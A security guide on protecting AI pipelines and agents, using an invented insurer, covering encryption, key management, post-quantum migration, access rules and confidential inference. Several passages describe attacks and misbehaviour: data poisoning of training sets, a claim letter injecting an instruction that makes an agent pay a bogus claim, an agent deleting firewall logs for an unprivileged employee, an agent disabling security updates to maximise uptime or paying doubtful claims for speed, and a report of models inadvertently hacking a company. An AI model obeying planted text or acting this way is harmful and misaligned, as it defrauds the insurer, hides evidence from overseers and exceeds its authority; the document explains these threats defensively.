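# Encryption, Access Control and Monitoring for AI Pipelines and Agents

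## What has to be protected, and the three kinds of control

An AI pipeline is the chain of systems that collects data, trains a model on it, stores the model, serves it to users and, increasingly, lets it act. An agent is an AI model in a program that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. A tool call is an agent's request for another system to read, write, compute or send something. Three kinds of control protect the pipeline. Encryption makes data and model files unreadable to anyone who lacks the key. Access control limits what each person, service or agent may reach. Logging and monitoring record what happened and help people notice when something in the record looks wrong. All three are decades older than modern AI, but the valuable assets are now in different places, and one holder of keys is a program that acts on text from strangers.

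This example uses an invented insurance company and invented figures. The company downloads an open-weight model, which is a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers learned in training). The model has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The insurer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on two million old claim letters and builds an agent on it. The agent handles 10,000 claims a day in about 40 recorded steps each, which makes about 400,000 steps a day, or nearly five per second around the clock. It reads a policy database, emails customers and can pay up to 500 euros on a claim. If it paid the limit on every claim, it would pay out 5 million euros a day.

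### From the first letter to the live agent

Published guides divide the AI pipeline into different stages. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with five partner agencies, has six, from planning to monitoring. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the American research organisation RAND, has four: design, develop, deploy and operate. For a security team, the inventory of what has to be protected matters more than where one stage ends and the next begins. The insurer's inventory is shown below.

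| Stage | Worth copying | Worth altering |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting letters | Names, injuries, bank details | The letters the model will learn from |
| Fine-tuning | The same letters, in one readable set | Training code, the downloaded base model |
| Storing the model | The fine-tuned weights | The weights file itself |
| Serving answers | Prompts and retrieved policy records | Standing instructions, retrieved documents |
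| Running the agent | Credentials for database, email and payments | Payees, addresses, the agent's stored notes |
| Keeping logs | Copies of nearly everything above | Entries that would expose a theft |

The right-hand column is easy to underrate. A model learns its decision rules from data, so anyone who can change the data can change the rules, as NSA and its partners point out. This attack is known as data poisoning. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses are on domains that have lapsed. Anyone who buys those domains controls what later downloaders receive from them. The agencies estimate that an effective attack costs roughly 1,000 dollars in many cases and 60 dollars in some. If the insurer's base model learned from web data of this sort, the insurer has little chance of checking it. The insurer's own two million letters have a different weakness.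 Customers wrote them, so everyone who ever filed a claim has contributed to the training set.

Leading AI developers worry most about the weights. RAND (2024) explained why in a study of how to keep them from thieves. The file concentrates everything a developer has spent on data, research and computing, which for OpenAI's GPT-4 meant a reported 78 million dollars in training costs. A thief needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and can then use it without restrictions or monitoring. (Know-how is harder still to guard. In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) the researchers observe that a brief conversation can give away a valuable technique, with no file for anyone to encrypt.)

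The 2024 study excludes models that are already public, because there is no value in guarding one copy when anyone can download another. The insurer's base model therefore doesn't need to be kept secret, but the insurer still needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy. The fine-tuned version needs the same protection as the letters, because attackers can sometimes work back from a model's outputs to details of its training data, a technique called model inversion. RAND expected the size of leading models, which run to terabytes, to make copying easier to notice or prevent, but the insurer's 140 gigabytes would pass through a one-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes.

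Once the model is deployed, the assets to protect are smaller and more scattered. An agent's working memory may hold a customer's request, the policy records fetched to answer it and the secret keys for every connected service. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain warn in May 2026 guidance that keeping data and keys together in this way makes agents attractive targets. A token for the insurer's payment system is only a few dozen characters long, but it may well be worth more to a criminal than the whole weights file.

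### Who might do it

An outside intruder starts with no access and has to gain it, perhaps through a stolen password or an unpatched server. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the 2024 study of weight theft, which identified 38 distinct routes of attack and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Irregular is a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study. AI is now making the least skilled attackers more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as sophisticated methods became cheaper and easier to obtain, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signatories sell security products, which is a reason to discount the urgency of the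 warning a little, but not its claim that sophisticated attacks are becoming easier.

An insider already has the access an intruder is trying to gain, and agents give insiders a new way to exceed it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has permission to delete the logs even though the employee does not.

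The cloud operator is also a risk, because the insurer rents its processors and the operator's administrators control the machines on which letters and weights are unencrypted during computation. Even if the operator is not hostile, one dishonest employee or compromised administrator account could expose them. Encrypting the disks gives little protection against an operator that also holds the keys.

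An attacker can plant text for an agent to read without having any access to the insurer's systems. For example, a claimant can include a line in a letter telling the agent to approve the claim, and the insurer's own systems will deliver it to the agent. This is called prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, if the insurer rewarded its agent for closing claims quickly, the agent might pay doubtful claims because that is faster than investigating them. In a real case in July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

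### Keys, hashes and signatures

Cryptography relies on an algorithm and a key. Barker (2020), in *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that the algorithm may be public. Security depends on keeping the key secret.

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to turn readable plaintext into ciphertext and back again. The usual choice is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which works on blocks of 128 bits with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits and is fast enough for bulk data such as two million letters. The difficulty is getting the key to the other party. If every pair among *n* parties wants a private channel, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is six for four parties and 499,500 for a thousand.

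Public-key encryption avoids most of this with pairs of mathematically related keys. The owner publishes one key and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key decrypts, and nobody can efficiently work out the private key from the public one. A thousand parties then need a thousand key pairs for this purpose. The method is much slower than AES, so systems usually use public-key methods to establish a fresh symmetric key, then encrypt the data with that key using AES. A customer's browser does this when it uploads a letter to the insurer's website.

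A cryptographic hash function condenses an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, and recovering the input from that value is impractical. The insurer can compute the hash of its weights file when training ends and again before loading the file onto a server. If the two values match, it can assume that the file has not changed. The check fails if an intruder can replace both the file and the stored hash.

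A digital signature closes that gap. The signer computes the hash and applies a private key to it, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. An intruder without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a doctored file. But neither tool can detect a fault that was there before signing, so if the insurer signs a training set with a poisoned letter in it, the signature will still verify.

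Recent findings have raised doubts about the public-key methods in this toolkit. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and did not name the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and told people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the most widely used public-key methods. The replacements are post-quantum methods, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards and wants organisations to adopt them faster.

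AES has so far held up better. In July researchers found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, but the attack affects no system in production, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). If Prince is right, the insurer's weak points are its key exchanges and signatures. Each of its AES-encrypted letters is safe only if the AES key was not exchanged using RSA or elliptic curves, because someone who recorded that exchange could later recover the key.

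### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. A claims handler proves her identity by signing in with a PIN and a hardware token, but she still needs authorisation to open her neighbour's medical report.

In security engineering, a principal is any person, service or agent whose authority an organisation can define, limit and record. The insurer's agent is a principal that authenticates with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that thieves can steal these when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. A thief can then authenticate as the agent, because the system checks only the key or token, not who is using it.

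Authorisation rules come in several styles. Role-based rules attach permissions to jobs, so that every claims handler may read motor policies. They are easy to audit but coarse. Attribute-based rules compare facts about the principal, the record and the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow a payment if the claim is open, the policy is in force and the amount is no more than 500 euros. These rules can be as fine-grained as needed, provided somebody keeps the underlying facts correct. Relationship-based rules depend on links between things, so that a principal handling a claim may read the policy it falls under, but loses access when the claim closes.

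The choice decides how much an agent can reach. With the role of claims handler, the insurer's agent could read every motor policy in the database at any hour, while the relationship rule would limit it to the policies behind its open claims. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a smaller example of excessive access, a calendar bot that can access all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. Such broad access violates least privilege, the rule that a principal should get only the access its present task needs.

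### Why each control needs the others

Suppose the insurer encrypts its policy database with AES-256 but adds no other control. A burglar who steals the disks gets only ciphertext, but an intruder who steals the agent's token gets the records, because the encryption works as designed and the database decrypts them for him as it would for the agent. Barker notes that anyone who has the key can easily recover the plaintext. Who can read the records therefore depends on who may use the key, which access rules have to determine.

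With the relationship rule in force, the stolen token gives access only to policies with open claims. But rules become less effective over time, as when an administrator adds an exception for a test and forgets to remove it, or a closed claim stays marked as open in the database. A log can reveal this, for example by showing that the agent's identity read 3,000 policies last Tuesday with no matching claims.

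Logs also depend on the other controls. They hold customers' details, so they need encryption. They are unreliable evidence if the agent, or whoever has hijacked it, can edit them, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends running agents in enclaves with no write access to logs. Even when a log is intact, an intruder acting under a trusted agent's identity leaves entries that look legitimate, which delays detection. This mutual dependence is consistent with RAND's mapping of fifteen families of control across its four stages, in which access control, secure storage and logging appear at every stage, while runtime monitoring begins only at deployment.

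A planted instruction can get past all three kinds of control. Suppose a letter gets the agent to pay 480 euros on a bogus claim. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. It decrypted the letter with a key it was entitled to use, paid within its limit, and left about forty accurate log entries. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The insurer's agent reads sensitive injury reports and pays out money, so the insurer is already taking more risk than the six agencies would accept.

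## Encrypting data and model files in storage and in transit

Managing keys is most of the work of encrypting a pipeline, and it is harder than choosing a cipher. A security team first classifies the data, then chooses a cipher, creates keys and decides where to keep them. After that, it encrypts and signs the files. For as long as the files exist, the team has to replace old keys and eventually retire them.

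### What to encrypt, and with what

The NSA and its partners ask organisations to classify their data by sensitivity and, in general, to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. The insurer's letters include details of injuries and bank accounts, so they belong in its highest class, as do the fine-tuned weights. Under the agencies' rule, the agent's draft replies belong there too. A one-line confirmation then gets the same protection as the medical report behind it, but the insurer does not have to assess each output separately.

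For stored data the agencies recommend AES-256, which they consider resistant to quantum computers. AES encrypts only 16 bytes at a time, so a program also needs a method for applying it to a whole file. The usual choice is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which encrypts a running counter with AES and combines the resulting stream with the file bit by bit. GCM also computes a 16-byte tag from the ciphertext and the key, and decryption fails if anyone has changed even one bit.

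GCM's counter is 32 bits long, so it runs out after about 2³² blocks of 16 bytes, or 64 GiB. Past that point the keystream would repeat, and an attacker could XOR two stretches of ciphertext to get the XOR of their plaintexts. Each encryption also starts from a value called a nonce, which must never be reused under the same key because that would repeat the keystream too.

The insurer's 140 GB model is too large for a single GCM operation. Splitting it into 28 files of 5 GB is more practical than using three larger pieces, which would also satisfy the limit. A program shouldn't use any decrypted data until it has checked the tag, and with smaller files it can check each one as it arrives. If one file is damaged, the server fetches only that 5 GB again. At 3 GB per second, one processor core decrypts all 28 files in only about 47 seconds.

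### Envelope encryption and the key service

Each of the 28 files gets its own data key, a string of 256 random bits, so the insurer has 28 secrets to protect besides those for letters and backups. Envelope encryption reduces the problem to protecting one key. The insurer encrypts every data key with a master key, which it keeps in a separate key-management service.

1. The program that saves the model signs in to the key service and requests a data key under the master key for weights.
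2. The service checks that this program may use that master key. It generates a data key and returns two copies, one readable and one encrypted ("wrapped") with the master key.
3. The program encrypts a 5 GB file with the readable copy, stores the wrapped copy beside the ciphertext and wipes the readable copy from memory.
4. When a server needs the file, it sends the wrapped key to the service. The service checks the server's permission, unwraps the key, records the request and returns the readable key.

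The master key never leaves the service, which usually holds it in tamper-resistant hardware. A thief who copies the whole storage account gets 28 encrypted files and 28 wrapped keys, and can't open any of them. The insurer can cut off a server by withdrawing the server's permission at the key service, without changing the files. However, any key the server has already unwrapped will still work.

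This arrangement makes the key service a single point of failure. If it goes down, servers that restart can't load the model. If an administrator destroys the master key, the model is lost even though all 140 GB are still on the disks. Sending the service a request for each of two million letters would be slow, so the insurer could use one data key for each day's letters, with a new nonce for every letter. Larger batches need fewer requests, but a leaked key exposes more customers.

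Letting the cloud operator create and manage the master key is easiest, but the operator can then decrypt the files. The insurer could instead keep the master key in its own hardware and have the operator's systems request each unwrapping, but it would then have to run a service that must always be available. Even this doesn't hide the data while the operator's machines are computing on it. The next section covers protections for that stage. For storage devices, NSA and its partners recommend cryptographic hardware and software that meet FIPS 140-3, a US standard for testing such products.

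### Replacing and retiring keys

Organisations rotate (replace) keys on a schedule and whenever one may have leaked. Envelope encryption makes this quick. The service creates a new version of the master key, unwraps the 28 data keys with the old version and wraps them again with the new one. This re-encrypts only 896 bytes of key material and leaves the 140 GB of encrypted weights unchanged.

Wrapping a data key again under a new master key doesn't change the data key itself, so a thief who unwrapped it earlier can still open the file. To prevent this, the insurer has to generate new data keys and re-encrypt the files, but even that doesn't protect copies the thief has already taken. Automatic rotation in many cloud services doesn't even rewrap the existing data keys. It uses the new master key for future requests and keeps the old version to unwrap existing data keys. An insurer that suspects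 a theft therefore shouldn't assume that the next scheduled rotation will deal with it.

Before retiring an old master key, the insurer re-wraps everything that depends on it, then disables the key for about a month before destroying it. If a forgotten backup still needs the key, the insurer can re-enable it during that month. Some organisations destroy keys deliberately to erase records. NSA and its partners tell organisations to erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them, by destroying the encryption key, erasing the storage blocks or overwriting the data.

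### Signing datasets and models

The GCM tag shows that nobody without the data key has changed a file, but it doesn't show that the 28 files belong together. An attacker who can write to the storage account could replace the seventh file with the seventh file of last month's model, along with its old wrapped key, and the old file would decrypt without an error.

To prevent this, the insurer writes a manifest, a document that lists the hash of each file in order, the model's version number and the hash of the training set. A release engineer signs it. Before loading the model, each server verifies the signature, recomputes all 28 file hashes and compares them with the manifest. The server must then check that the version is current, because last month's complete model also has a valid signature.

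Datasets change more often than models, and the 2025 guidance covers them in more detail. NSA and its partners want organisations to sign the original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. The database should be append-only where feasible, and each revised item should be added as a new entry with the change documented. Software should check the database's certificate whenever a training run opens the database. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database. For example, when a clerk at the insurer corrects a date in a letter, the old version remains and the new one carries the clerk's signature. If a bad record turns up later, the insurer can see who added it and which models were trained on it.

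A valid signature on a public dataset doesn't show that the contents are harmless. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot and have it published before editors remove it. NSA and its partners cite an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The agencies therefore recommend searching for anomalies and filtering the data before every training run, though they concede that filtering at web scale is a "best-effort endeavor". They also want the developers of base models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. A developer can certify this in good faith and still be wrong, because the certification doesn't cover compromises nobody has found yet. A signed model file can also be unsafe to open, since some older formats, including those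 built on Python's pickle, can run code as they load. The insurer should prefer a format that stores only numbers.

### Encryption between machines

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, usually protects data moving over a network. It combines a public-key exchange with AES, and the server proves its identity with a certificate and a signature. The insurer can require mutual TLS between its own services, in which the client presents a certificate too. NSA and its partners recommend TLS with AES-256 or post-quantum encryption for data in transit.

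Many networks decrypt TLS traffic where it enters. When a customer sends a letter through an insurer's website, the load balancer decrypts it and may forward it unencrypted. If it does, an intruder on the internal network can read every letter sent this way. The insurer needs a separate encrypted connection for each hop, including from the website to storage, from storage to the training machines, and from the agent to the policy database.

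The links between training machines are harder to protect because they carry so much data. Suppose the insurer trains all 70 billion weights on eight machines. After each training step, every machine holds 140 GB of proposed corrections to the weights, called gradients, which the machines must average. With a common method, each machine sends 2 × 7/8 × 140 GB, or 245 GB, per step, which takes about five seconds over a 400-gigabit link. Encrypting at that speed in software could occupy ten or more processor cores, and these links often bypass the operating system's normal networking. PyTorch, a widely used training library, sends such messages unencrypted and accepts them from any machine that can reach it, because its developers intend it for trusted private networks.

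Researchers have shown that an eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct training examples from gradients, so an unencrypted link can expose the letters as well as the model. The insurer can use network cards or switches that encrypt in hardware at full network speed, or it can keep the training machines on an isolated network. Isolation costs less, but one compromised machine inside the network can intercept the others' traffic. On rented machines, the insurer must ask the cloud operator which of these protections it provides.

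### The post-quantum standards

Most connections today use public-key methods that rely on the difficulty of problems such as factoring very large numbers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve these problems, so NIST published three replacements in August 2024.

| Standard | What it does | Where the insurer would use it |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Lets two parties agree on a fresh key | TLS connections |
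| ML-DSA | Makes digital signatures | Certificates, model manifests, dataset revisions |
| SLH-DSA | Makes signatures that rely only on hash functions | Signatures that must last for many years |

In ML-KEM, the receiver publishes a public key. The sender uses it to produce a shared secret and a ciphertext that hides the secret, then sends the ciphertext. The receiver recovers the shared secret with the private key, and both sides derive their AES key from it. The public key contains a grid of numbers *A* and a list *t* = *As* + *e*, where *s* is known only to the receiver and *e* is a list of small random errors. Anyone could find *s* with school algebra if the errors were left out, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when they are included, even on a quantum computer. Finding *s* is a lattice problem, and ML-DSA relies on a related one.

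The new methods have larger keys and signatures. At the highest security level, an ML-KEM public key takes 1,568 bytes, compared with 32 for a common older method, and an ML-DSA signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64. The difference is negligible next to a 5 GB model file, but it can strain a small device. SLH-DSA signatures are larger still, from about 8,000 to 50,000 bytes. For US national security systems, Stern (2026) lists AES-256, ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest levels, and two older hash-based methods for signing software and firmware, but not SLH-DSA.

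The argument for signatures that don't depend on lattices became stronger on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while the other three support the security of lattice methods (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. An independent group of cryptographers found that it would take far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Anthropic nevertheless said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). For key exchange, many services run ML-KEM alongside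 an older method and derive the key from both, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

### The statements of December 2026

On 2 December, NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The same day, NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call.

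None of these statements identified the affected algorithms. NSA's technical guidance tells operators to remove several encryption methods. The list is poor evidence of what the companies found, although some readers took it as a clue. The guidance doesn't describe any of the methods as broken, and none had been approved for national security systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds*.

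At first it was also unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government meant their unpublished findings, which are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They also brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

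That date is the best public indication of how serious the findings are, because the two companies know the details and have given themselves up to seven months. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports a similar view from Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, who called the move a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. Outsiders can't weigh that risk properly while the findings are secret. But the practical advice hardly depends on the details, and even the experts who played down the alarm in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) told businesses to move quickly.

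### What to change first

NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the danger as the inequality *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years migration takes and *z* is the number of years until a working attack exists. Suppose the insurer must keep injury reports confidential for 30 years and needs two years to migrate. A report that arrives just before migration ends is then at risk from any attack developed in the next 32 years. An access token that expires in an hour carries almost no such risk.

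The insurer should therefore start with the key exchange on connections that carry long-lived secrets across networks outsiders could tap. These include the connections used to receive customers' uploads, send letters to rented training machines and copy backups to a second site. The insurer should also include the connection to the key service, because it carries readable data keys.

Signatures mostly pose a different problem, because a future attack can't put a forged model on last year's servers, and the insurer can re-sign a manifest in seconds. The US government's timetable reflects this difference. A June executive order requires the government's most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures a year later, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026). NIST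 has since promised to withdraw the old standards on a faster schedule, Soghoian reports.

Hardware is the exception because many devices check a signature on their firmware, the built-in software that starts them, and their owners may be unable to change the signature method after purchase. NSA therefore puts firmware signatures near the top of its list. If the insurer buys servers next month that accept only an old signature method, it may have to keep that weakness until it scraps them. Otto notes that new equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. The insurer can write the same condition into its own contracts.

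For everything else, the insurer needs an inventory of where it uses public-key methods, which is also NSA's first step. It should ask its cloud operator for a migration plan, since the operator runs many of these connections, and make algorithms easy to replace (cryptographic agility). For systems that can't yet change, NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, according to Matishak and Martin. Files encrypted with AES-256 can stay as they are, provided the master key that wraps their data keys is also an AES key.

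### Failures and how to test for them

An engineer may paste an unencrypted data key into a configuration file in the same storage account as the letters, so a thief who copies the account can read them. The insurer can test for this by copying the account to a machine that has no access to the key service and checking that someone who didn't build the system can't open a letter there.

Backups are often unencrypted because the nightly backup program reads the database through an ordinary login. The database decrypts the records for the program, which then copies them to cheap storage. The insurer should test last month's backup by restoring it on an isolated machine, first without permission to use the key service and then with it. If the first attempt succeeds, the backup isn't encrypted. If the second fails, the backup is unusable, possibly because someone destroyed a key too early.

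Training programs also save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that let them resume after a crash. A checkpoint may hold a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight, with each number taking four bytes. For the insurer's model, that is 840 GB, six times the size of the finished file. Engineers tend to leave checkpoints in temporary folders. To find unencrypted copies, the insurer can search all its storage for large files and try to compress a sample of each, since plain text and most model weights shrink but properly encrypted data doesn't. Compressed files can pass this test unencrypted, so the insurer should also check that the key service's records show a matching data-key request for each large file.

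The insurer can test signatures by changing one byte in one of the 28 files and checking whether a server refuses to load the model. It should then try to load last month's complete, correctly signed model, which the server should also refuse.

An engineer can test network encryption by sending a test letter that contains an unusual phrase and searching captured internal traffic for it. The engineer can also connect to each service without a certificate to see whether it responds. A server that supports ML-KEM may fall back to an older method without warning when the other side doesn't support it. To check the post-quantum migration, the insurer should therefore record which key exchange each connection used over a week, starting with connections to the key service.

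## Protecting data while a model is computing on it

A model normally can't compute on encrypted data. It produces an answer by multiplying numbers that represent the prompt by its weights, and according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), this calculation requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Once a server has unwrapped the insurer's data keys and started work, the letter, the draft reply and the weights are therefore readable in the memory of a rented machine. The operator's administrators can read them there, and so can any intruder who gains the administrators' privileges.

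This limits what an AI provider can mean by "end-to-end encrypted". In a messaging app, the phrase means only the two people's devices hold the keys, and the company's servers pass along ciphertext. With an AI service, the model is one of the ends, and it runs on the provider's computers. At most, the text can stay encrypted from the user's device to one sealed program in the data centre, where the provider's staff can't read it. The user still has to trust whoever wrote the program and whoever made the chip.

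Some services have provided weaker protection than their descriptions implied. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in Venice, one such service, whose own server could replace the key that encrypts replies. An insider could have substituted their own key and read them.

### A confidential request, step by step

The sealed program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or change its memory. Early TEEs were small and needed specially written programs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer ones hold an entire virtual machine, so developers no longer have to write custom software for them. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. In both, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that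 the operator's software never receives.

Suppose the insurer runs its model this way and sends it a letter about a broken wrist.

1. As the virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the program that serves the model.
2. The serving program creates a key pair inside the TEE. The hardware then signs a report that contains the software hashes and ties the new public key to them. This signed statement of what the hardware is running is an attestation.
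3. The insurer's client checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the hashes match a version the insurer has approved and that debugging is off.
4. The insurer's key service makes the same checks, then releases the data keys for the 28 model files.
5. The client uses the public key from the report to encrypt the letter. The program decrypts it inside the TEE, and the model writes a reply.
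6. The program encrypts the reply before it leaves the TEE, and the client decrypts it.

The client can leave the third step to a separate verification service. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one arrangement, in which an Intel service checks the evidence for the AI company Cohere. (The chip makers' signatures will need post-quantum replacements like any others.)

In the fourth step, the key service checks proof of which software a server is running, as well as the server's credentials, which a thief can steal. If an administrator adds a line of code to copy every letter, the software's hash changes and the key service withholds the keys. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* leaves the final decision on whether to trust a machine to this service.

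The insurer has to protect every program that handles readable text. In Anthropic's design, two servers do this. One receives a prompt and splits it into tokens (the word fragments a model works with), and the other runs the model. The insurer's agent adds a third program, which combines letters and policy records into prompts. If that program runs on an ordinary rented machine, the machine's operator can read the letters there, so protecting the model does little to keep them private.

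An attestation also identifies the software but does not reliably identify the machine at the other end of the connection. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) covered research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines steps 3 and 5 in one connection. An attacker can divert the connection so that the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

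### What it costs in speed

Most of a model's arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory, so the letter has to travel between chips. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts the link to the main processor and supplies a second attestation for the GPU. With several B200s, the mode encrypts the links between them as well. Many other AI chips lack such features. The TEE on the main processor then has to pass them readable data, and Anthropic says it will rely on its computing providers for physical and hypervisor security until that gap closes. (A hypervisor is the software that divides one machine among several virtual ones.)

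Two benchmarks measured the slowdown by running each model with confidential mode on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used a single H100 in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used up to eight of the newer B200s, also with Intel TDX, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Model | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
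|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, compressed | One B200 | 1 to 32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
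| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | Four B200s | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Two in-house models of about 40 billion weights | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Much of the spread comes from software. The main processor drives a GPU with a stream of small commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that each one takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One popular serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of a 9-billion-weight model, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step 141% slower when the processor sent the commands one by one, but only 4% slower when it recorded them once and replayed them as a single command. The GPU's arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up because the hardware has to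 encrypt every byte, and this causes the slowdown in training.

Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, so the insurer should treat their best figures as what a well-tuned system can achieve. Wang and colleagues, who work for Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for a single H100. The first word of an answer also took 22% longer to arrive with Mistral and 28% longer with Qwen, a delay users would notice.

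The insurer's 140 GB model fits on one B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory, so it can avoid traffic between GPUs. Work that fills ten GPUs in ordinary mode would need about twelve at the H100 rates, but little more than ten on well-tuned B200s. Loading the weights could take 40 seconds instead of three at the slowest transfer rate Asad and Grunseid report, but a server loads them only when it starts.

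### Services built this way

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and initially ran it only on its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. The servers keep nothing after answering a request, and administrators have no special access to them while they are running. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* also requires non-targetability, meaning an attacker should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine.

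Apple supplements the TEE with an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestations rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key isn't enough to fake a server. Apple was phasing in the full set of protections on Google Cloud over the summer of 2026.

Google's Private AI Compute runs on the company's TPU chips. According to The Hacker News (2025), the user's device and a front-end server attest to each other before the request travels to the model over encrypted channels. The service discards inputs and results when the session ends, so a later intruder finds no old conversations. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the architecture, the code for attested sessions and the relay that hides users' network addresses, according to InfoQ (2025). NCC Group (2025) reported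 weaknesses that it rated as low risk, and Google said it had fixed or was fixing them. An audit like this covers only the version the auditors saw, but outsiders can repeat the checks after each update if the company publishes its program files, as Apple promises to do.

Meta's Private Processing brings AI features to WhatsApp, where messages are end-to-end encrypted. The diversion attack that Sardar's team found affects Private Processing, among other systems, and the flaw is rated high severity.

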